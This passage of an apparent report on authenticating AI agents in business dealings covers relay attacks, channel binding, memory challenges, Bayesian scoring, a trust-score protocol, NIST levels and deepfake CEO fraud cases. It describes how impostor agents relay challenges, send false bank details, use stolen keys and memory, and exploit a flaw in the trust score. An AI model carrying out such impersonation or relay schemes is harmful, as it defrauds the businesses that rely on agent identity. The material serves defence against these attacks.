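       |<-- 4. right answer ------|                       |
       |                          |                       |
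       |<-- 5. false bank --------|                       |
       |       details            |                       |
```

The sales agent treats the challenge as a check by an ordinary customer and answers honestly. Including a random number doesn't prevent this, because the answer is fresh. A harder question doesn't help either, because the sales agent does the work. If the impostor passed on every later message unchanged, it could read the conversation but do little else. The main damage comes in step 5, when the impostor uses the trust earned by the sales agent's answer to send a message of its own.

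Contactless cards and car keys are vulnerable to the same attack. A thief holds one radio device near a card in someone's pocket, while an accomplice holds another at the shop's terminal. One defence is *distance bounding*, in which the terminal measures how long the card takes to reply. Radio signals travel at the speed of light, so every extra metre between card and terminal adds about 6.7 nanoseconds to the round trip. The card's part of the exchange is simple enough to take almost no time, so the delay from a relay is noticeable.

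This hardly works for software agents. AgentDID's readiness probe takes about six seconds, and a busy model could easily take a second longer. A round trip over optical fibre to the other side of the world adds only about 0.2 seconds. Any deadline that an honest agent can reliably meet therefore leaves enough time for a relay. Distance is also weak evidence of identity, since the supplier may move its sales agent to another data centre at any time.

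A better defence is to tie the answer to the connection. When two agents open an encrypted connection, they agree on a temporary secret, and each can calculate a digest from it. The sales agent then signs a text that contains:

- the random number;
- the names of both agents;
- the digest of this connection;
- the purpose, such as "accept order 201 for $18,000, payment to the usual account".

In the diagram, the impostor has a separate connection to each agent, each with a different secret. The sales agent signs the digest of its connection to the impostor. The purchasing agent sees that this digest differs from that of its own connection and rejects the answer. The names alone might not be enough, because the impostor could have introduced itself to the sales agent as the purchasing agent. The stated purpose prevents anyone from using a signature on one order to support another order or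 new bank details.

A2A allows messages to pass through an honest intermediary, but with this method the purchasing agent would reject them, because the intermediary also has two connections. In that case, the sales agent can sign the complete order, including the recipient's name, and the purchasing agent can check that signature however the order arrived.

Binding doesn't show what produced the answer. If the supplier has quietly switched to a cheaper model, its sales agent can forward a model test to the advertised model, sign the reply and return it over the right connection. Every digest will match, but the purchasing agent will learn only that the key's holder vouches for the answer, not which model will handle the order.

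### Questions about a shared past

A thief who has only the sales agent's key can sign anything but doesn't know what happened in March. Questions about shared dealings can therefore catch a thief who passes the signature check.

Suppose the purchasing agent asks three questions, each with 20 equally plausible answers. The thief guesses one answer correctly 5% of the time. How often the genuine agent is right depends on its memory, so the table uses the recall rates that Goyal and Ray measured after model upgrades (for notes, the better of the two). If each answer is independent of the others, the chances of passing are:

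| Sender | All three answers right | At least two right |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine agent, fixed schema, 98.8% recall | 96% | Over 99.9% |
| Genuine agent, fixed schema, 84.5% recall | 60% | 94% |
| Genuine agent, notes, 47.5% recall | 11% | 46% |
| Thief who guesses | 0.01% | 0.7% |

Accepting two right answers out of three helps an honest agent with a moderately good memory, and a thief who guesses still rarely passes. But memory failures are seldom independent. If the sales agent lost everything from July in a faulty update, it will fail every question about July. It may still be the genuine agent, with its key and the supplier's authority intact. The purchasing agent can't simply accept "I lost my memory", because an impostor would say the same. Someone at the manufacturer should therefore phone the supplier.

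The questions are useless against a thief who has stolen the memory file as well as the key. A thief with a better model than the supplier's may remember more than the genuine agent. Operators often keep the key and the memory on the same server, so one break-in can expose both. Outsiders also know some of the answers, since the haulier knows about a late delivery and the bank knows what the manufacturer paid.

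Each question also reveals part of the secret. An impostor asked "What discount did you give us after the late delivery in March?" learns that there was a late delivery and a discount. If it relays the question to the sales agent, it also learns the amount. The purchasing agent should therefore use each question only once. With 200 past orders and three suitable facts about each, it has 600 questions, enough for 200 checks of three questions each. But an agent can sign any number of challenges with a private key without making the key easier to guess.

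Cryptography can let agents reuse the same questions for longer. In a *password-authenticated key exchange*, both agents enter the answer into a calculation on their own machines and exchange only the results. They end up with the same temporary key only if their answers match. An eavesdropper learns nothing useful about the answer, and an impostor can test only one guess per attempt. However, both agents must store the answer in exactly the same form, because "5%" and "five per cent" would produce different keys.

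## How the signals combine: probability theory and a proposed scoring rule

Signatures, style tests and memory questions catch different impostors, so the purchasing agent can learn more from several signals than from any one, if it weights each correctly. Probability theory gives a rule for setting those weights.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

Suppose the sender is either the genuine agent (G) or a thief (T), and the purchasing agent makes an observation E, such as a passed style test. By Bayes' rule,

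P(G | E) = P(E | G) × P(G) / P(E)

P(T | E) = P(E | T) × P(T) / P(E)

Here P(G) is the probability that the sender is genuine before the observation, P(G | E) is the same probability afterwards, and P(E | G) is the probability that the genuine agent would pass the test. Dividing the first line by the second removes P(E):

P(G | E) / P(T | E) = [P(G) / P(T)] × [P(E | G) / P(E | T)]

The left side is the *posterior odds*. The first bracket is the *prior odds*, and the second is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the observation is if the sender is genuine than if it is an impostor. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. Many biometric devices use the inverse of this ratio, according to Cambridge Algorithmica's *Iris Pattern Matching using Score Normalisation Techniques* (2006).

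For a second observation F, the purchasing agent multiplies again, by P(F | G, E) / P(F | T, E). These are the probabilities of F for a sender that has already produced E. If E doesn't change the probability of F once the sender is known, they reduce to P(F | G) and P(F | T), and the purchasing agent can multiply ratios it measured separately.

This condition is called *conditional independence*, and it must hold separately among genuine agents and among thieves. The rule still allows the two results to be correlated when both groups are combined. A sender that passes the style test is more likely to know about March simply because it is more likely to be genuine.

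### The purchasing agent's case

The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Before any check, the purchasing agent assigns a probability of 0.949 that the other party is the genuine sales agent, 0.05 that it is a stranger and 0.001 that it is a thief with the sales agent's key.

The message carries a valid signature, which rules out only the stranger. The thief's probability rises slightly, from 0.1% to 0.001 / (0.949 + 0.001), or 0.105%, because the two remaining senders share the stranger's 5% in proportion to their earlier probabilities.

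The purchasing agent then compares the message with the sales agent's usual style. The genuine agent passes this test 90% of the time and the thief 10%, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 9 and a fail has a ratio of 1/9. If the sender fails, the purchasing agent asks about a past order. The genuine agent gets such questions wrong 5% of the time and the thief 80%, so a wrong answer has a ratio of 1/16.

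| Evidence | Odds, genuine to thief | Probability of a thief |
|---|---|---|
| Valid signature | 949 to 1 | 0.105% |
| Valid signature, style test passed | 8,541 to 1 | 0.012% |
| Valid signature, style test failed | 105 to 1 | 0.94% |
| Valid signature, style test and memory question failed | 6.6 to 1 | 13.2% |

Even after two failures, the sender is probably genuine, because thieves were so rare to begin with.

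The signature's likelihood ratio depends on the type of impostor being considered. It is extremely high against a stranger, 1 against the thief, and 51 against impostors as a group, because one impostor in 51 has the key. Better protection against key theft would raise the group ratio, but a longer key would not.

A sender's request is also evidence of who sent it. Suppose one in 1,000 of the genuine agent's messages asks for payment to a new bank account, while half of thieves' messages do. The request then has a likelihood ratio of 1/500. After a valid signature, the odds that the sender is genuine are 949 to 1, and the request reduces them to about 1.9 to 1. The probability that the sender is a thief rises to 34%. In this example, the request is stronger evidence of a thief than the failed style test and the failed memory question combined, which have a ratio of 1/144.

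### When two tests amount to one

A correct answer to the memory question has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.20 = 4.75. If the sender has also passed the style test, multiplying the odds after that test by 4.75 gives about 40,600 to 1, but only if the two tests are conditionally independent.

Suppose instead that one thief in ten broke into the supplier's server and took the message archive and the memory file. These thieves always pass the style test, and they answer the memory question correctly 95% of the time, as the genuine agent does. The other thieves have only the key. They never pass the style test, and they guess the correct answer to the memory question about 12% of the time.

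Thieves overall still pass the style test 10% of the time and the memory question 20% of the time, so measuring each test separately wouldn't show that the results are linked. But any thief who passes the style test must have the files, and will answer the question as well as the genuine agent. After a style pass, the ratio for a right answer is therefore 0.95/0.95 = 1. The odds stay at 8,541 to 1, and more questions of the same kind won't raise them. If the purchasing agent had multiplied the odds by 0.95/0.20 = 4.75, it would have overestimated them almost fivefold.

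Dependence can also make a genuine agent look like a thief. An upgrade may change the sales agent's style and damage its memory at the same time. Suppose the genuine agent fails the memory question 40% of the time when it has also failed the style test, but only 5% of the time overall. If thieves still fail 80% of the time, the wrong answer has a ratio of 1/2 instead of 1/16, and the probability of a thief after two failures is 1.9% instead of 13.2%.

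A second check helps more if the same break-in wouldn't defeat it. One example is calling the supplier on a number from the original contract, because a thief who has copied the server can't answer the supplier's phone.

### How costs set the threshold

To decide whether to accept an order, the purchasing agent needs to know what each kind of mistake would cost. Let A be the cost of a false acceptance and R the cost of a false rejection. Accepting has an expected cost of P(T) × A, and rejecting has an expected cost of P(G) × R. Accepting is cheaper when

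P(G) / P(T) > A / R.

If a false acceptance is 10 times as harmful as a false rejection, the odds that the sender is genuine must exceed 10 to 1, so the purchasing agent can tolerate a 9.1% probability of a thief. It would accept the sender in the first three rows of the table above and reject it only after both failures. If a false acceptance is 1,000 times as harmful, the limit is just under 0.1%. A valid signature alone then falls slightly short, and the agent would accept only the sender that also passed the style test.

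The purchasing agent usually has a third option, which is to hold the order while someone at the manufacturer phones the supplier. Suppose the call costs $20 in staff time and always exposes a thief. A false rejection costs $200. A false acceptance costs $2,000 on a small order and $200,000 on a large one, which gives the same ratios as before. Accepting without a call then has these expected losses:

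| Evidence | Small order | Large order |
|---|---|---|
| Valid signature | $2 | $211 |
| Valid signature, style test passed | $0.23 | $23 |
| Valid signature, style test failed | $19 | $1,879 |
| Valid signature, both other tests failed | $263 | $26,349 |

The $20 call is worth making for the small order only if the sender fails both tests. It is always worth making for the large order, though by a small margin if the sender has passed the style test. The manufacturer could therefore phone about every large order without scoring it.

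### Requiring both tests, or either one

Many systems avoid probabilities and use a simpler rule, accepting either only senders that pass every test or any sender that passes at least one. Combining tests can improve accuracy and make a system harder to deceive, as Bowyer and Flynn point out in *Fusion of Face and Iris Biometrics* for systems that recognise people. But combining two tests with a simple rule can also do worse than using the better test alone.

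The computer scientist John Daugman, who developed methods for recognising people by their irises, showed why. For two independent tests, the error rates under the "both" rule are

false acceptance = a₁ × a₂

false rejection = r₁ + r₂ − r₁ × r₂

where a₁ and a₂ are the tests' false acceptance rates and r₁ and r₂ their false rejection rates. An impostor has to fool both tests, but a genuine sender is turned away if either one fails it. Under the "either" rule, the two formulas change places.

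Take a strong test that is wrong 0.1% of the time about genuine agents and impostors alike, and a weak one that is wrong 10% of the time. Among 100,000 genuine senders and 100,000 impostors, the expected numbers of errors are:

| Rule | False acceptances | False rejections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong test alone | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Weak test alone | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Pass both | 10 | 10,090 | 10,100 |
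| Pass either | 10,090 | 10 | 10,100 |

Adding the weak test multiplies the total number of errors by about 50. Daugman's example in *Combining Multiple Biometrics* uses error rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and either rule produces 5.5 times as many errors as the stronger test alone.

Likelihood ratios avoid this problem. A pass on the strong test has a ratio of 999, and a fail on the weak test has a ratio of 1/9. Multiplied together, they give 111, so the verifier accepts if the two kinds of error are equally bad and impostors are as common as genuine senders. With the results reversed, the ratio is 1/111 and it rejects. The verifier therefore follows the strong test when the two disagree, and makes 200 errors.

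The weak test becomes useful when the costs differ enough. If a false acceptance costs 500 times as much as a false rejection, a likelihood ratio of 111 is too low to justify acceptance, and the verifier should accept only senders that pass both tests. Requiring both produces far more errors but cuts the total cost from 50,100 units with the strong test alone to 15,090. In this example, it lowers the total cost once the cost ratio exceeds 111, and that threshold is higher if impostors are rarer than genuine senders. Weighting by likelihood ratios adapts to these differences. If the ratios are correct, it does at least as well on average as the better test alone, because ignoring the other test is always an option.

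A verifier can also make the weak test more lenient before combining it with the strong one. Suppose the weak test wrongly rejects only 0.02% of genuine senders but lets 60% of impostors through. Requiring senders to pass both tests then produces 120 false rejections and 60 false acceptances, 20 fewer errors than the strong test alone. Daugman writes that the "both" rule helps if the weak test's false rejection rate is less than twice the strong test's error rate, or 0.2% here. By his method of counting errors, that limit is too high. At 0.15%, there would be about 250 false rejections alone, more than the strong test's 200 total errors. The rate has to be below about 0.1%.

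In the mailing-list discussion *Read two biometrics, get worse results*, mheyman (2005) objected that Daugman's result holds only if the system must decide even when the tests disagree. A verifier could instead leave those cases undecided. The 0.1% and 10% tests both misjudge the same sender in only 20 of the 200,000 cases, a tenth of the strong test's errors. But they disagree about 20,160 senders, each of whom needs another check, so the manufacturer would have to make a phone call for about one message in ten.

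### The OpenA2A trust score

Fane's identity protocol, OpenA2A AIP, combines signals in a different way. It gives each agent a trust score between 0 and 1, a weighted sum of nine factors. The newest draft, from August 2026, keeps the weights of the July draft. (It also makes the agent sign its own name along with each challenge, which the July draft did not require.)

| Factor | Weight | What the identity provider measures |
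|---|---|---|
| Verification status | 25% | Share of signature checks that succeed |
| Uptime | 15% | Responses to health checks |
| Action success | 15% | Share of actions completed |
| Security alerts | 15% | Active alerts, weighted by severity |
| Compliance | 10% | Adherence to security frameworks |
| Isolation | 10% | How well the agent is sealed off from other software |
| Age and history | 5% | Length of operation |
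| Drift | 3% | Consistency with past behaviour |
| User feedback | 2% | Ratings from people |

An agent that scores 0.90 or more is at Level 4, the highest, and is eligible for sensitive operations such as payments. Level 3 starts at 0.75 and is for normal operations. Level 2 starts at 0.50 and comes with restricted access and monitoring. An agent that scores below 0.25 is blocked.

Suppose a thief steals the sales agent's key and behaves nothing like the agent. The drift factor falls to zero and the other eight factors stay perfect. The score is 1 − 0.03 = 0.97, so the thief remains at Level 4, the top level. Even if age and user feedback also scored zero, the total would be 0.90, still just enough for Level 4. The drift factor has the second-lowest weight, even though it is the most likely to expose a thief who passes every signature check.

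Adding up points can be sound, because the logarithms of likelihood ratios also add up. The purchasing agent could therefore turn its odds into points. With base-10 logarithms, a passed style test would add 0.95 points and a failed memory question would subtract 1.20. An invalid signature would subtract so many points that nothing else could make up for it. But in Fane's formula, a factor can never lower the score by more than its weight. An agent that failed every signature check but was otherwise perfect would score 0.75 and stay at Level 3, although a verifier would still refuse its messages under the protocol's separate rules for signatures.

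Taken literally, the formula can also rank an agent whose signature nobody has checked above one that has passed every check so far. It multiplies each factor by a "confidence" between 0 and 1 that reflects how much data the provider has, but if there are no data at all, it drops the factor and spreads its weight over the others. Suppose an agent has passed the few signature checks it has had, which gives that factor a confidence of 0.2, and has perfect scores with full confidence on every other factor. It scores 0.80. If nobody had ever checked its signature, it would score 1.00.

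The protocol also requires the identity provider to raise a high-severity alert when it detects drift, and to take 5% off the score, or 10% if the drift recurs. The 5% penalty lowers the thief's score to about 0.92. The alert then lowers the security factor by an amount that the draft doesn't specify. A drop of a little over two percentage points would end Level 4 status. If the alert reduced the factor to zero, the score would be 0.77, which still allows normal operations.

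The provider may also suspend the agent, whatever its score. Actions outside an agent's declared permissions carry larger penalties, up to 20% for a financial action. An operator can require that a person always approve certain actions. These rules could stop the thief when the score doesn't, but suspension is optional, and a provider can notice drift only in behaviour it can observe. The purchasing agent should therefore check the separate alerts rather than rely on the total.

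Fane's score was also designed for a different purpose, judging whether an agent deserves trust. Uptime is relevant to trust, but a thief's server may be as reliable as the supplier's, so uptime has a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence of identity. The draft doesn't derive its weights from data on honest or compromised agents, so the score can't be interpreted as the probability that an agent is honest or compromised.

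### NIST's assurance levels

The odds rule needs probabilities that the purchasing agent can only estimate. An *assurance level* avoids this by requiring a fixed set of checks based on how much harm a mistake could do. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Proud-Madruga and colleagues, 2025) defines such levels for US government services. It applies to people and doesn't explicitly address authentication between machines, so the purchasing agent can use its levels only as a template.

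An organisation first rates the possible harm from an impostor as low, moderate or high, and this gives it a starting level of 1, 2 or 3. It chooses levels separately for *identity proofing*, which establishes who someone is when they enrol, and for authentication each time they return. The authentication volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) requires the following:

| Level | What the person must prove | Longest time before a new check |
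|---|---|---|
| 1 | Control of at least one factor | 30 days (recommended) |
| 2 | Control of two different kinds of factor | 24 hours (recommended) |
| 3 | Control of a key that can't be exported from its hardware, plus a second factor | 12 hours (required) |

A factor is something a person knows, has or is, such as a password, a device with a key, or a fingerprint. Two passwords count as one factor, and this rule is a rough safeguard against dependent tests. It works fairly well for people, because a pickpocket who takes a phone doesn't also get the password its owner has memorised. But a single break-in can expose both an agent's key and its memory, so requiring a key and a remembered secret doesn't give the same protection.

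Temoshok and colleagues don't accept knowledge questions as a factor, since other people may know the answers. They accept biometrics only in combination with a physical device. By analogy, a sales agent that signed a challenge, remembered the late delivery and wrote in its usual style would have proved only one factor. The odds rule also counts the memory and the style as evidence, because it uses anything that distinguishes the likely senders. The levels are stricter because they are designed to guarantee a minimum of protection whoever the attacker is.

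The NIST guidelines allow extra checks when something looks wrong, such as a login from an unexpected place or from a cloud service. Such warning signs don't change the assurance level, and their absence can't replace an authentication factor. The cloud example would need changing for agents, because most honest ones run in a cloud.

An organisation can also set different levels for different functions. NIST's *Digital Identity Risk Management* associates changing where a payment goes with the second level of identity proofing, and viewing one's own personal details with the first. The organisation must also consider whether the checks would keep out legitimate users, which is the harm caused by false rejections. If it relaxes a requirement for that reason, it can compensate elsewhere, for example by reviewing payments more strictly.

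The purchasing agent could use both approaches. It could require a valid signature on every message, regardless of the odds, and a phone call for any change of bank details. For other signed messages, it could use the odds to decide whether another check is worth doing.

### Why assurance stays bounded

A careful calculation gives the purchasing agent *bounded assurance*, which is justified confidence in an identity, with a stated limit and assumptions. The least certain assumption is the prior probability of a thief. After a valid signature and two failed tests, the probability of a thief was 13.2%, assuming that thieves send one message in 1,000. It would be 1.5% if they sent one in 10,000, and about 60% if they sent one in 100. The right prior also varies with the order, since a large payment attracts more thieves than a small one. Estimating it well would require records of past fraud,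 which a manufacturer that has never noticed a theft doesn't have.

The likelihood ratios are uncertain for a similar reason. The purchasing agent can use eight months of messages to estimate how often the genuine agent passes the style test, but it has no messages from thieves to estimate how often they would pass. The manufacturer could hire people to imitate the sales agent. Even if none of 50 imitations passed, the true pass rate for such imitators could be as high as 5.8%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, the ratio for a pass would be about 16, whereas using the observed rate of zero would make it infinite.

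Real thieves may also be better than hired ones, and they can adapt. If a thief learns to pass the style test 90% of the time, a pass and a fail both have a ratio of 1, and the test is worthless. After a pass, a purchasing agent that still used a ratio of 9 would put the probability of a thief at 0.012% instead of the correct 0.105%.

Because the signals are dependent, further questions can raise the odds that the sender is genuine only up to a limit. Suppose that one thief in ten has copied everything the sales agent has, including its key, memory and instructions. This thief passes every test at least as often as the genuine agent, so passing tests can never raise the odds above 0.949 to 0.0001, or 9,490 to 1. If a false acceptance would do more than 9,490 times as much harm as a false rejection, the purchasing agent should not accept the order based only on what the sender says, and should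 confirm it another way.

The calculation also omits some senders, such as the genuine sales agent influenced by injected instructions. Leaving out a possibility amounts to giving it a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. Adding this one would help only with tests that a hijacked agent is more likely to fail than an uncompromised one, and a hijacked agent would normally pass tests of its key and memory.

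Finally, a correct result can become outdated. Under NIST's *Session Management*, a user can continue after one successful login until the session ends. Suppose a check leaves a 0.012% probability of dealing with a thief, and there is a 0.1% chance each day that someone takes over the sales agent. The total probability rises to about 0.11% after one day and about 3% after 30 days, so the check is out of date within hours. Time limits for repeating a login reduce this risk, and the latest version of the guidelines adds advice on monitoring during a session, according to NIST's *Change Log*. For the parts order, the purchasing agent should repeat its checks just before it releases the payment, even if the sales agent passed them at the start of the negotiation.

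## How people recognise one another: psychological experiments and a fraud case

When the purchasing agent's tests are inconclusive, someone at the manufacturer phones the supplier and has to decide whether the voice belongs to the sales manager they know. People make such judgements many times a day, mostly without effort. Psychologists have studied for decades how people do this and how often they are wrong.

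### From a familiar face to a name

People recognise each other by face, voice, build, gait and clothes, by the place where they meet, and by what they remember doing together. Most of the research concerns the face. In 1986 the psychologists Vicki Bruce and Andrew Young proposed a model of face recognition that Young (2018), in *Faces, people and the brain*, describes as a first attempt that has lasted surprisingly well. In outline, recognising a friend involves four steps:

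1. The viewer's visual system builds a description of the face.
2. The description activates a *face recognition unit*, a stored representation of one known face that responds to any recognisable view of it. The face now seems familiar.
3. The unit activates a *person identity node*, which gives access to what the viewer knows about the person, such as their job. The person's voice or name can activate the same node.
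4. The viewer retrieves the name.

The process can stop partway. Someone who meets their dentist in a supermarket may be sure they know the face but have no idea from where. The setting would have helped them at the dental surgery. A later version of the model places the feeling of familiarity at the person identity node, but the feeling still comes before any facts about the person.

A brain injury can impair one step of recognition and spare another. One amnesic patient matched 88% of the famous faces she saw to the right names but could recall nothing about the people's lives. Burton, Young and colleagues, in *Understanding covert recognition*, discuss a man known as PH, who can't knowingly recognise familiar faces but processes them normally in indirect tests. They produced a similar pattern in a computer version of the 1986 model by altering one set of connections. Damage of that kind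 could explain PH's condition, although the simulation doesn't prove it.

PH has *prosopagnosia*, the inability to recognise faces. People with severe forms may not recognise their closest relatives by sight. Young notes that they still recognise the same people by voice or name, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science also mentions clothes. Face and voice are thus partly separate ways of identifying the same person, and someone who loses one can use the other.

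The feeling of familiarity can also be false. In *Yapay zekayla oluşturulmuş bir yüzü ayırt etmeyi öğrenebilir misiniz?*, a July 2026 article in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet, the psychologist Amy Dawel explains that AI-generated faces tend towards the average of the faces in their training data. This makes them feel more familiar than real faces, and slightly more trustworthy. Dawel and her colleagues asked 45 adults to pick the one AI-generated face out of three. Before being trained in the task, the adults were right 41% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Spotting an artificial face differs from spotting a false copy of a friend's face, but both are harder if the viewer relies on whether a face feels right.

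### Familiar and unfamiliar faces

People are much better with faces they know than with faces they don't. Jenkins, White and colleagues (2011), in *Variability in photos of the same face*, gave 20 British students a shuffled pack of 40 photographs, 20 each of two Dutch celebrities the students didn't know, and asked them to make one pile for each person. The students could make as many piles as they liked. The correct number was two, but they made between 3 and 16, with a median of 7.5.

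Twenty Dutch volunteers who knew both women then sorted the same pack, and almost all made two correct piles. The photographs were therefore good enough to identify the women, but only for people who knew how each woman's face varied with age, lighting, camera and expression.

Most of the students' mistakes were false rejections, in which they sorted photographs of one woman into several piles as if they showed different people. On average, a student put a photograph of one woman in the other's pile less than once. The balance between the two kinds of error depends on the photographs. *Expressive Faces Confuse Identity* reports that people also mistook two actors for one when the pictures showed varied expressions, but hardly ever when the expressions were neutral.

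The instructions also matter. In *The Role of Within-Person Variability in Forming Stable Face Representations*, Andrews and Burton (2013) told half of their participants that the pack contained only two people. The others again averaged 7.5 piles. In a later test with pairs of photographs, participants who had been told the number were more accurate, probably because they had had to work out how such different pictures could show the same person. A closed list of candidates also makes a classifier's task easier, but a person in the street or a purchasing agent usually doesn't have one.

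Jenkins and colleagues suggest that being familiar with a face means understanding the ways that particular face can vary. If so, familiarity is limited to the range of variation someone has seen. A colleague may recognise a person's adult face but not their childhood photographs, while an old school friend may recognise only the child. If the purchasing agent's eight months of messages all concern routine orders, it may likewise fail to recognise the genuine sales agent when that agent first reports a warehouse fire.

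People are also readier to accept a photograph as a good likeness when they know the person well. In another of the experiments by Jenkins and colleagues, 20 students rated how closely 480 photographs resembled the 40 British celebrities they showed. Photographs of a celebrity got higher ratings when more of the students knew that celebrity, with a correlation of 0.95. This is a problem for passports, because Britain asks someone who has known the applicant for at least two years to certify that the photograph is a true likeness, and almost any photograph of the applicant will seem so to someone who knows them that well. All the photographs in the experiment were genuine, so it doesn't show whether familiarity also makes people readier to accept a forgery.

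### Passport officers' errors

Passport officers compare unfamiliar faces for a living. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) describes a test of 30 officers at their desks in Sydney. Students posed as applicants and handed over a card with a code number. When the officer entered the number, a laptop showed a photograph of either the student or someone who looked similar. The officer had ten seconds to decide whether the photograph showed the student. The students didn't know which photograph was on the screen, so they couldn't give away the answer by looking nervous.

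The officers wrongly accepted 14% of the false photographs and wrongly rejected 6% of the genuine ones. Under the odds rule, an officer's "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 0.94/0.14, or about 6.7, so it is weaker evidence than the style test in the purchasing agent's example. At these rates, if 10 of 10,000 applicants were impostors, the officers would reject eight or nine of them and about 600 honest applicants.

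Real checks are probably harder than this test. The genuine photographs were only days old, and the researchers had to choose each false one from a small group of students of the same sex, whereas a criminal can look for a passport whose owner resembles them. In a second test, 27 officers and 38 students compared new photographs with two-year-old ones or with the photographs on current official documents. Together, the two groups correctly classified only 70.9% of the pairs showing the same person, but 89.4% of those showing different people. The officers took much longer than the students but were not significantly more accurate overall.

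Experience made no measurable difference either, though some officers had over twenty years of it. Some officers made no mistakes, while others scored below 70% on tasks where guessing gives 50%. White and colleagues therefore recommend choosing staff for their ability. They suggest that practice doesn't help because officers rarely find out whether a decision was right. People rarely learn of their mistakes in ordinary life either because, as Jenkins and colleagues observe, someone who fails to recognise a stranger on a second meeting assumes that this is a new person.

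Adding software doesn't necessarily remove human error. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, a program searched passport photographs and listed possible matches, and people made the final decision. Participants were wrong on about half of the lists, and officers who checked about 60 such lists a day did no better than untrained students. The software may well have been more accurate than the people. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, current systems reliably beat most people at comparing two unfamiliar faces, but it is unclear how they compare with people who know the face.

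### How people weigh one sense against another

A person who both sees and hears a colleague has to combine the two impressions. Psychologists have studied such combinations most precisely in a simpler task, judging the size of an object by sight and touch. Each sense gives an estimate with some random error. If the errors are independent, the most accurate combination weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance. For sight (S) and touch (T), the weight of sight is

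w = (1/σ²ₛ) / (1/σ²ₛ + 1/σ²ₜ).

Four people in one experiment judged the height of a ridge about 55 millimetres tall. They saw it on a three-dimensional display and felt it through devices that pushed back against the thumb and index finger. They could detect height differences of about 8.5% by touch alone. They could detect differences of about 4% by sight alone when the image was clear, and about 20% when the researchers had added a lot of visual noise. With these figures, the formula gives sight a weight of 82% for the clear image and 15% for the noisy one.

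The researchers then secretly made the ridge that people saw up to 6 millimetres taller or shorter than the ridge they felt. People's judgements fell between the two heights, close to where the formula predicted. They were also more precise with both senses than with either alone. The amount of noise changed unpredictably and each ridge was present for only one second, so people must have adjusted the weights within that second. None of them reported noticing that the two heights had differed.

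People can thus combine evidence almost perfectly without knowing any probability theory, at least when they judge size and the errors are random, but a forger's errors are not random. If people weigh cues to identity in the same way, a sharp video picture will influence them strongly, because sharp pictures are normally accurate. But a fraudster can supply a sharp picture and the genuine person may be calling on a bad line, so the clarity of a signal doesn't show whether it is authentic.

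### The fraud against Arup

In mid-January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, an engineering firm with more than 18,000 employees, received a message that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. It said that the company had to carry out a secret transaction, according to the South China Morning Post. The employee was suspicious, but he joined a video conference, where he saw people who appeared to be the finance chief and several colleagues. China Daily (2024) reports that his doubts then faded. Over about a week, he made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, totalling HK$200 million, which Fortune (2024) puts at $25.6 million. He learned of the fraud when he raised the matter with headquarters, Dezeen reports.

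The police said that everyone on the call except the employee was an imitation, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024). The fraudsters had used recordings they found on YouTube to make *deepfakes*, which are artificial video or audio that imitates a real person. The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million* adds that the fraudsters had told other employees to attend and backed up the story with emails, WhatsApp messages and one-to-one video calls.

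Several faces and voices on the call matched, and the colleagues' presence suggested to the employee that they accepted the finance chief as genuine. In an ordinary meeting, this would be strong evidence, because an impostor would have to fool or recruit everyone in the room. Here it all came through one video connection that the fraudsters controlled. Anyone who could fake one participant could fake the others by the same method, so each extra face added very little evidence, though it may have added pressure. A police superintendent quoted by Tech Monitor said that the employee made the transfers because the people in the conference looked real.

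The fraudsters had also recorded the call in advance, and the employee never exchanged a word with the finance chief, according to *LCQ9*, a written answer from the Hong Kong Government to the city's legislature. The false finance chief gave his instructions, made an excuse to end the meeting and continued by instant message. A police inspector told The Standard that fraudsters pose as bosses because subordinates generally don't interrupt them, and that they leave quickly to avoid questions.

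The police advise people to test a suspicious caller in several ways. These tests differ in what they would have caught:

| Test | A recording, as in the Arup case | A live impostor with a copied face and voice |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the caller to turn their head | Exposes it, since the picture can't respond | Works only if the software distorts the moving face |
| Ask about something only the two would know | Exposes it | Works unless the impostor has learned the answer |
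| Phone the person on a number from the company's own records | Exposes it | Exposes the impostor unless the fraudsters control that line too |

Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, says in the World Economic Forum's *This engineering firm was hit by a deepfake fraud* that nobody had compromised any of the firm's systems. Much like a hijacked sales agent, the employee was genuine and used his own access to send the money, so a bank that checked his identity would have found nothing wrong.

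Such cases were rare in police records then. The Hong Kong Government counted three deepfake frauds in 2024, compared with 9,204 cases of telephone deception. Attempts seem to have become more common since. In a survey by the research firm Gartner, cited in Help Net Security's *Trio accused of using deepfake CEOs and bogus lawyers to scam businesses* (2026), 41% of security chiefs reported at least one incident in the past year involving a deepfake on an employee's audio call, and 36% reported one on a video call. These figures include failed attempts but not deepfakes that nobody noticed.

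### When the second opinion is false too

A careful employee might ask for confirmation from someone else. US prosecutors allege that three men and their accomplices planned for this. According to Biometric Update's *Deepfake CEOs, stolen lawyer identities fuel alleged $129M fraud*, the indictment, unsealed on 5 November 2026, describes the following method:

1. The group found an employee who could approve large transfers and sent a message in the chief executive's name about a confidential deal. The employee had to sign a non-disclosure agreement.
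2. On a telephone or video call, the group used AI to imitate the chief executive's voice and sometimes face.
3. The false chief executive referred the employee to a lawyer at an international firm.
4. Another member of the group played the lawyer, usually under the name of a real one, and told the employee where to send the money.

An employee who looked up the lawyer would therefore have found a real person at a real firm. The group allegedly took about $129 million this way between July 2024 and February 2026. Help Net Security reports that one defendant kept a handwritten script for the lawyer's calls, with lines meant to stop victims from talking to their colleagues. No court has yet tested these claims.

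A similar fraud cost Fideuram, an Italian private bank, 95 million euros. Its chair received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from the parent company's chief executive, and then a call in the cloned voice of a senior lawyer, as Biometric Update's *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud* reports. The authorities have recovered about 53 million euros.

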